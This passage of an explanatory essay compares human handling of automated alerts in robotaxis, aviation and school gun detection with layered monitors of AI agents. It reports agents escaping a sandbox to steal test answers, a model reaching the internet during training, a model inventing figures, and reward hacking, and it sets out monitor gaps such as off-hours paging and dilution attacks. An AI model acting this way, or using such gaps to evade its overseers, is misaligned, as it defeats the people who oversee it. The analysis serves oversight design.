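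Operators can at least answer the most urgent requests first. If 5 of the 25 requests each minute come from cars that are blocking emergency vehicles, answering those first takes a quarter of the operators' time, and those cars hardly wait. After 20 minutes, new requests from the other cars would face a wait of nearly seven minutes instead of five. Some requests would also be out of date by then, since police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions. Operators therefore need to see the scene as it is when they answer.

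The car's behavior during a wait matters as much as the length of the wait. Smith distinguishes a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place from one that pauses in a traffic lane. A five-minute wait is a nuisance for passengers in the first case, but it blocks the road in the second.

Waymo's main change was to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This makes more sense than hiring enough operators to handle the worst day. In the example, 13 operators could keep up with 25 requests a minute, but a city-wide outage might produce ten times as many. The requests also had the same cause, so a single piece of information could answer most of them. Waymo promised to revise its emergency procedures and expand its training for first responders as well.

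The change removes a check that Waymo had introduced "out of an abundance of caution". Some of those confirmations may have prevented a mistake, though Waymo has not published how often. But a person's answer can also be wrong, as it was with the school bus in Austin.

### Reviewers who tire

The queue example assumes that the hundredth answer is as careful as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) instead assumes that reviewers always answer in time but grow less reliable as they work. Its simulation concerns AI agents that can run commands, edit files and deploy software. A guard, a monitor built from fixed rules and a language model, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer.

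Turan labelled 125 actions by hand and deliberately included many hard cases. Of the 125 actions, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. The penalty was 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for sending a safe action to the reviewer. With these penalties and a perfect reviewer, sending almost everything for review gave the lowest penalty.

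Turan then made the reviewer tire. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before getting tired. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 60% of dangers after 45 reviews and only 20% from the 65th onwards. There are now two ways for a danger to get through: the guard can allow it, or a tired reviewer can approve it.

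| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Best share of actions to review | Dangers that get through at that share | Dangers that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two-thirds or three-quarters of the actions. But capacity mattered more than the choice of threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who reviewed everything let through 39% of dangers, slightly fewer than a reviewer with a capacity of 25 at the best possible review rate.

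An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26%, the attack always failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded about 80% of the time under either policy.

Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The fatigue curve isn't fitted to data from real reviewers, and the evidence on alert fatigue is too uncertain to supply one that is. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect and never recovers, whereas real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and they take breaks. The simulation is a good reason to measure how reviewers' accuracy changes over a shift, but it doesn't justify using the 64% as a target.

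Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Their agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. If human reviewers differ as much, whether an alert is upheld may depend on who is on duty.

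### Who may stand an alert down

The person who cancels an alert needs to see the evidence and be able to stop the response. The reviewers at Kenwood could see the evidence but couldn't stop the response, because the precinct acted on a telephone call and not on the alert's status. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that people overseeing AI need to recognise when to intervene and have enough control to do it. They also say that organisations must assign these roles explicitly. An administrator who receives a picture of a possible gun "for awareness" has no assigned role but will still feel some responsibility.

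Organisations should also decide in advance which source to follow when two conflict, because the crew at Überlingen had only seconds to choose between a controller and TCAS. For a school, a workable rule is that anyone who sees a gun calls the police at once, while anyone who has seen only the alert contacts the safety office, because they have no evidence that the reviewers lack. Before sending officers in response to an alert, the police should ask the same office whether the alert is still active, which they had four minutes to do at Kenwood.

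The safety office must then be reachable, since the principal tried to contact its staff. If nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds, the call should go to a deputy who can see the same information.

After the students sued, Omnilert said that a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026). That rule would have prevented the police response at Kenwood, but it is too strict in general because reviewers can be wrong. An injured student is also suing Omnilert over a fatal shooting at a Nashville school in January 2025, alleging that the system failed to detect the gun. Anyone who doubts a cancellation should be able to ask for a new review. If the reviewers change their minds, they should send a new alert that refers to the old one.

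### Does a second person help?

In the earlier invented example, a monitor raised 10,098 alerts, 99 of them real. One reviewer who cancels 95% of the false alarms and 5% of the real alerts would cancel about 5 real ones. Suppose instead that two equally good reviewers must agree before cancelling an alert, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Who must agree to cancel | False alarms left standing | Real alerts wrongly cancelled |
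|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 500 | 5 |
| Two reviewers | 975 | 0.25 |

The second reviewer saves nearly five real alerts but adds 475 false alarms, or about 100 for each real alert saved. That is well worth it if a response means sending a technician to look at a valve, but not if it means sending armed police to a school.

A second review also takes time. The first reviewer would want to cancel 9,504 of the alerts, so the second would have to examine nearly every alert again. Ten operators who could otherwise answer 20 requests a minute would then answer only about 10, which could create a backlog on an ordinary day.

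Two people's mistakes are not really independent if they look at the same picture. In Florida, ZeroEyes has human analysts confirm each gun alert before it goes out, yet a middle school went into lockdown over a clarinet (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff forwarded the image because it closely resembled a gun, a spokesperson told CBS News (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*). The school system's reviewers then recognised the object as a bag of crisps. The second check worked there, but it would be more dependable if the second person had new information, such as another camera's view or a call to someone on the spot.

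Requiring a second person makes most sense for the step that is hardest to undo. In a refinery, that may be cancelling an alert and restarting the plant. In a school, it is usually sending armed officers, although a second check must not delay them when someone has heard shots. If two people don't have time to agree before a cancellation, one can cancel provisionally and the other can check immediately afterwards.

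### What to record

A log that contains only the final status would make Kenwood look like a success, with an alert that reviewers resolved in two minutes. The more revealing figure is the time until the last recipient knew. For the principal, that was at least 17 minutes after the cancellation. A useful log would contain:

- the original label, its probability and the image or reading behind it;
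- every later change, with the time, the person or software that made it and the reason;
- everyone who received the alert, and when each of them opened it and acknowledged any cancellation;
- everyone to whom a recipient forwarded it;
- when the response began and when it actually stopped;
- what the danger turned out to be.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish the people who correct individual outputs as they happen from those who look for patterns over weeks and redesign the system. The log is mainly for the second group. They could use it to find, for example, that one person in ten never opens cancellation messages, and change the display before an incident occurs.

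### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting.

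The article generally forbids anyone to act on a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Some police and border work is exempt. Other articles require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

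Article 14 sets no limit on how long a request may wait and no ratio of staff to alerts. It also does not require a cancellation to reach everyone who received the alert. A regulator could still argue that oversight with a 15-minute queue is not effective.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to cars or aircraft, because the Act leaves those to their own safety legislation. A camera system that detects guns rather than faces might count as high-risk if the police used it to decide where to send officers first, but this is less certain.

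## How far the road and aviation cases apply to monitors of AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), they were trying to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the company does not intend) during that test, so there were no alerts, and better alert handling would not have helped.

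OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the larger system the company now runs. Several layers of software reclassify an alert before it reaches a person, so the system is a good test of how far lessons from cars and aircraft apply.

### Four layers and a person

NDTV Profit describes the layers, which OpenAI numbers from 0 to 3:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even at the price of false alarms. It also passes on a random 5% of the activity that they did not flag.
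- Layer 1 is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
- Layer 2 is an investigating agent that takes up whatever the reviewer flags. It can check what a test was for, read the agent's earlier transcripts and run code to examine the evidence.
- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcripts with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs and records of past incidents. The result determines whether the system pages a person.

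The human responder then reviews the evidence, examines the affected systems and tries to contain any incident. Some critical alerts automatically pause the agent's work in the meantime.

Some work skips one or more layers. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and staff use of its coding agent, Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. When work skips the comparison with outside logs, the investigating agent can page someone directly.

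Layer 2 also has separate investigators for security and for alignment. An agent that lies about its results may pose no immediate security risk but still matter to researchers. When the security investigator cancels an alert, it therefore means only that nobody needs to step in now, and the agent may still have behaved badly.

As an invented example, suppose a chain like this monitors a million agent tasks, 100 of them dangerous. The probes flag 95 of the dangerous tasks and 5% of the rest. The reviewer, the investigator and the comparison with logs each uphold 95% of the real alerts they receive, and they uphold 2%, 5% and 20% of the false alarms, respectively.

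| After this layer | Real alerts left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| AI reviewer | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Investigating agent | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| Comparison with logs | 81 | 10 | 89% |

The responder gets about 91 pages instead of 50,000 flags, and nearly nine in ten of those pages are real. But 19 of the 100 dangers go unreported, even though each layer loses only 5% of the dangers it receives. The later layers have better evidence, so they may lose less than 5%, but they can't recover a danger that an earlier layer dismissed, because it never reaches them.

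### Fifteen minutes, or a weekend

When paging is on, high-priority security alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert. This doesn't include the time between the agent's action and that alert. For advanced training runs and internal Codex work, the reviewer checks at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A page that took the typical 15 minutes could then arrive up to 45 minutes after the action.

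In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. Monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) while it strengthened its containment. Eighteen minutes is quick for a security team, but an agent that acts every five seconds would take more than 200 actions in that time.

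OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI believes this would have left enough time to stop the agents.

By the time of the replay, OpenAI already knew what the agents had done and had spent three months improving its monitors. Diario TI's Spanish-language article *OpenAI* reports that no outside group has published a check of the result. The replay is good evidence that the new monitors can recognise this incident, but much weaker evidence that they would recognise the next one.

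The 30-hour margin also depends on somebody answering the page. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging people around the clock for all work. OpenAI pages responders at any hour only for its most advanced training. It limits paging for other traffic to working hours, and has switched it off for internal Codex work. The Hugging Face agents escaped during an evaluation, not a training run. If the working-hours rule covers evaluations, an alert at 7 pm on a Friday could wait 62 hours, until 9 am on Monday, and the agents would have had time to finish.

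OpenAI is working on a safeguard that could close this gap. It would automatically pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes, much like the chemical plant's interlock.

### Error rates that nobody has published

OpenAI has not published detection rates for the system. It reports that monitors built on its GPT-5.6 Sol model caught significantly more than monitors built on two related models, partly because it had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour an earlier version was missing in real traffic.

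The base rate is also unknown. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that OpenAI warned against using a set of six incident reports to judge how often its models misbehave. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the system's precision.

Some work may also go unmonitored. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, tested OpenAI's monitoring for three weeks in July and August 2026. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. With that gap, a monitor that caught 99% of the misbehaviour it examined would still miss about 11% of all misbehaviour. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the weaknesses the two groups found.

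Researchers have measured error rates for narrower tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested a detector for agents that reach the right answer without doing the work. For two of the models, the researchers checked by hand all 63 runs that the detector had flagged as cheating and confirmed every one. They then planted correct answers in runs that the detector had cleared. It missed 2 of 38 (5%) when nothing in the run accounted for the answer, but 43 of 45 (96%) when they planted the answer in a less obvious way.

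*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) studied agents that had permission to cheat on research tasks. A review panel that saw only the finished submissions cleared 33 of 505 cheating runs, or 6.5%. The most effective cheats evaded the panel least often, which is encouraging. But a finished submission is much less to judge than days of work by an agent with access to a company's computers, so the panel's miss rate gives no basis for estimating the rate at OpenAI.

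### Why an agent is harder to judge than an aircraft

TCAS can detect a conflict from distance, altitude and closing speed, without knowing the other pilot's intentions. But a monitor of AI agents often has to judge the purpose of an action. The Hugging Face agents, for example, were taking a hacking test, so they were supposed to attack computers, but they attacked the wrong ones.

Even with a full record, cheating can be hard to tell from honest failure. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) gave monitors an agent's task and final report, with or without a complete log of its actions. To meet the study's main criterion, a monitor had to rank attempted cheating as more suspicious than a comparable honest failure at least 70% of the time, and wrongly flag no more than 20% of honest failures as cheating. A more capable monitor separated the two better.

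Some dangers from AI agents, such as OpenAI's September breach, can be identified without considering the agent's reasons. For example, whether a computer in a sealed environment has reached the internet is a matter of fact. In such cases, designers can borrow more from aviation by setting a fixed limit and requiring an immediate response when it is crossed.

Monitors of AI agents usually have time to check an alert. A TCAS instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, whereas the replayed Hugging Face alert came more than a day before the break-in. Under the rule for capping delays, the monitors could have spent hours on further checks. But an agent that already has internet access may need only seconds to do something irreversible.

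The response to an alert about an AI agent is also less settled than in aviation. A pilot knows to start climbing on hearing "climb" and to stop on hearing "clear of conflict". OpenAI's responders have to work out what the agent did, which systems it reached and whether it is still active. Pausing the agent is the closest thing to a standard response, and a needless pause, like a needless short climb, usually wastes only some time. If a half-hour pause costs $10,000 and a breach would cost $10 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 0.1%, provided the pause prevents it.

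But a training run that paused for half an hour at each of 48 false alarms a day would make no progress. A pause also does nothing about the passwords an agent has already taken or the code it has left running on someone else's machine.

Aviation standards change slowly, as the six-year wait for the TCAS correction after Überlingen showed. OpenAI changed its safeguards repeatedly within five months:

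| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI reports adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions |
| August | It reports a two-week pause in some training while it expands monitoring coverage |
| September | It pauses its most advanced reinforcement learning to strengthen containment |
| October | It describes the four-layer system |
| November | It reports monitoring all internal deployments that use tools |

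The August entry comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and the November one from its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Frequent changes let a company fix a fault in weeks, whereas an airline might operate with one for years. The changes also make test results go out of date. METR and Redwood Research tested the version in use up to 21 July and published their summary on 22 October, a week before OpenAI described its expanded system.

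The models change too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that the evidence for trusting one generation may not be enough for the next, and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 tasks requires 300,000 tasks without that failure. At 5,000 tasks a day that takes two months, and by then the company may have a new model.

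Missed dangers are also harder to find afterwards when the monitor is watching an AI. If TCAS misses a conflict, the aircraft either collide or leave a radar record of how close they came, but a lie that an AI monitor misses may leave no evidence. In one of the six incidents that ITPro describes, a model could not retrieve the earnings figures a user wanted, so it made some up and presented them as data from the requested source. A user who received such figures might never find out that they were invented. Unlike aircraft and pedestrians, a monitored AI may also influence the alerts about its own behaviour.

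### Lessons that carry over

Uber's software in Tempe discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed. A monitor of AI agents can make a similar mistake if it judges each step separately. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 agents is misbehaving, and that an agent takes three odd steps, each five times as likely if the agent is misbehaving. If the steps are independent evidence, they multiply the odds of misbehaviour by 125 and raise its probability to about 1.2%. A monitor that judges each step separately never gets above 0.05%, and may dismiss all three.

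OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a few staff used a model built for long tasks, it misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, among other changes, before restoring limited use. However, *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* found that reading more of an agent's history helps to reveal cheating but does not always settle whether the agent's method supports its scientific claim.

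A company should also audit what its monitors dismiss, as OpenAI does for the probes with its random 5% sample. In the invented example, the sample would send another 47,500 pieces of work to the reviewer, almost doubling its load. On average, it would include only 0.25 of the 5 dangers that the probes missed. The sample is therefore an inefficient way to catch missed dangers, but a good way to measure how many the probes miss. Over 20 such days, the probes would miss 100 dangers and the sample would include about 5 of them, enough for a rough estimate of the total.

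An AI reviewer makes such an audit practical, since no team of analysts could read 47,500 extra cases a day. But even if the sample turns up nothing, there could still be about 60 missed dangers, however much work the agents did, because a 5% sample has about a 1-in-20 chance of missing all 60. The sample also will not expose a blind spot that the reviewer shares with the probes. The company should therefore also sample the cases that the reviewer and the investigating agent dismiss, and have people or a different model examine them.

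An auditor should also count the cases that the monitor could not judge. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the detector found cheating in 25.8% of one Gemini model's runs and reached no verdict on many others. The true rate could be as high as 54.6%, depending on how many of those undecided runs involved cheating. Counting them all as clean would be the same mistake as treating lost sensor data as evidence of safety.

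As at Kenwood, a reclassification has to reach everyone who received the alert. Inside OpenAI, that means at least the security team, the training team and any software that has paused the work. When customers use OpenAI's most capable models, its monitors do not routinely send flagged cases to the company's human reviewers. Where the system supports it, the monitors can pause the conversation and show the user what happened, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security staff. If OpenAI later changes its assessment, those staff need to know, or they may keep investigating a false alarm or ignore a real one.

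The list should also include anyone the agent may be attacking, so that they can change their passwords while the AI developer is still working out what its agent was doing. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models had done it.

Limiting the authority of AI agents is as useful as it would have been for MCAS. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes, to find weaknesses before a model in training does. But the September breach showed that an isolated environment may be less isolated than its builders think.

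### Lessons that do not

The rule that a crew should normally follow every TCAS instruction doesn't suit flags from an activation probe, because OpenAI deliberately tuned the probes to raise false alarms. In the invented example, stopping work at each flag would mean 50,000 needless interruptions to catch 95 dangers. The rule makes more sense for the few alerts that survive investigation, or that rest on a plain fact such as an outside connection from a sealed environment. For those, it is usually right to pause first and investigate afterwards.

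A company also cannot rely on a tested error rate the way an aircraft designer can rely on the failure rate of a well-understood part. The detector that caught 36 of 38 planted answers would have looked excellent if its developers had stopped testing there. The company has to vary its planted cases and repeat the tests whenever it changes the monitor or the model. Any published miss rate should come with the date, the versions of the monitor and the model, and the kinds of misbehaviour the testers tried.
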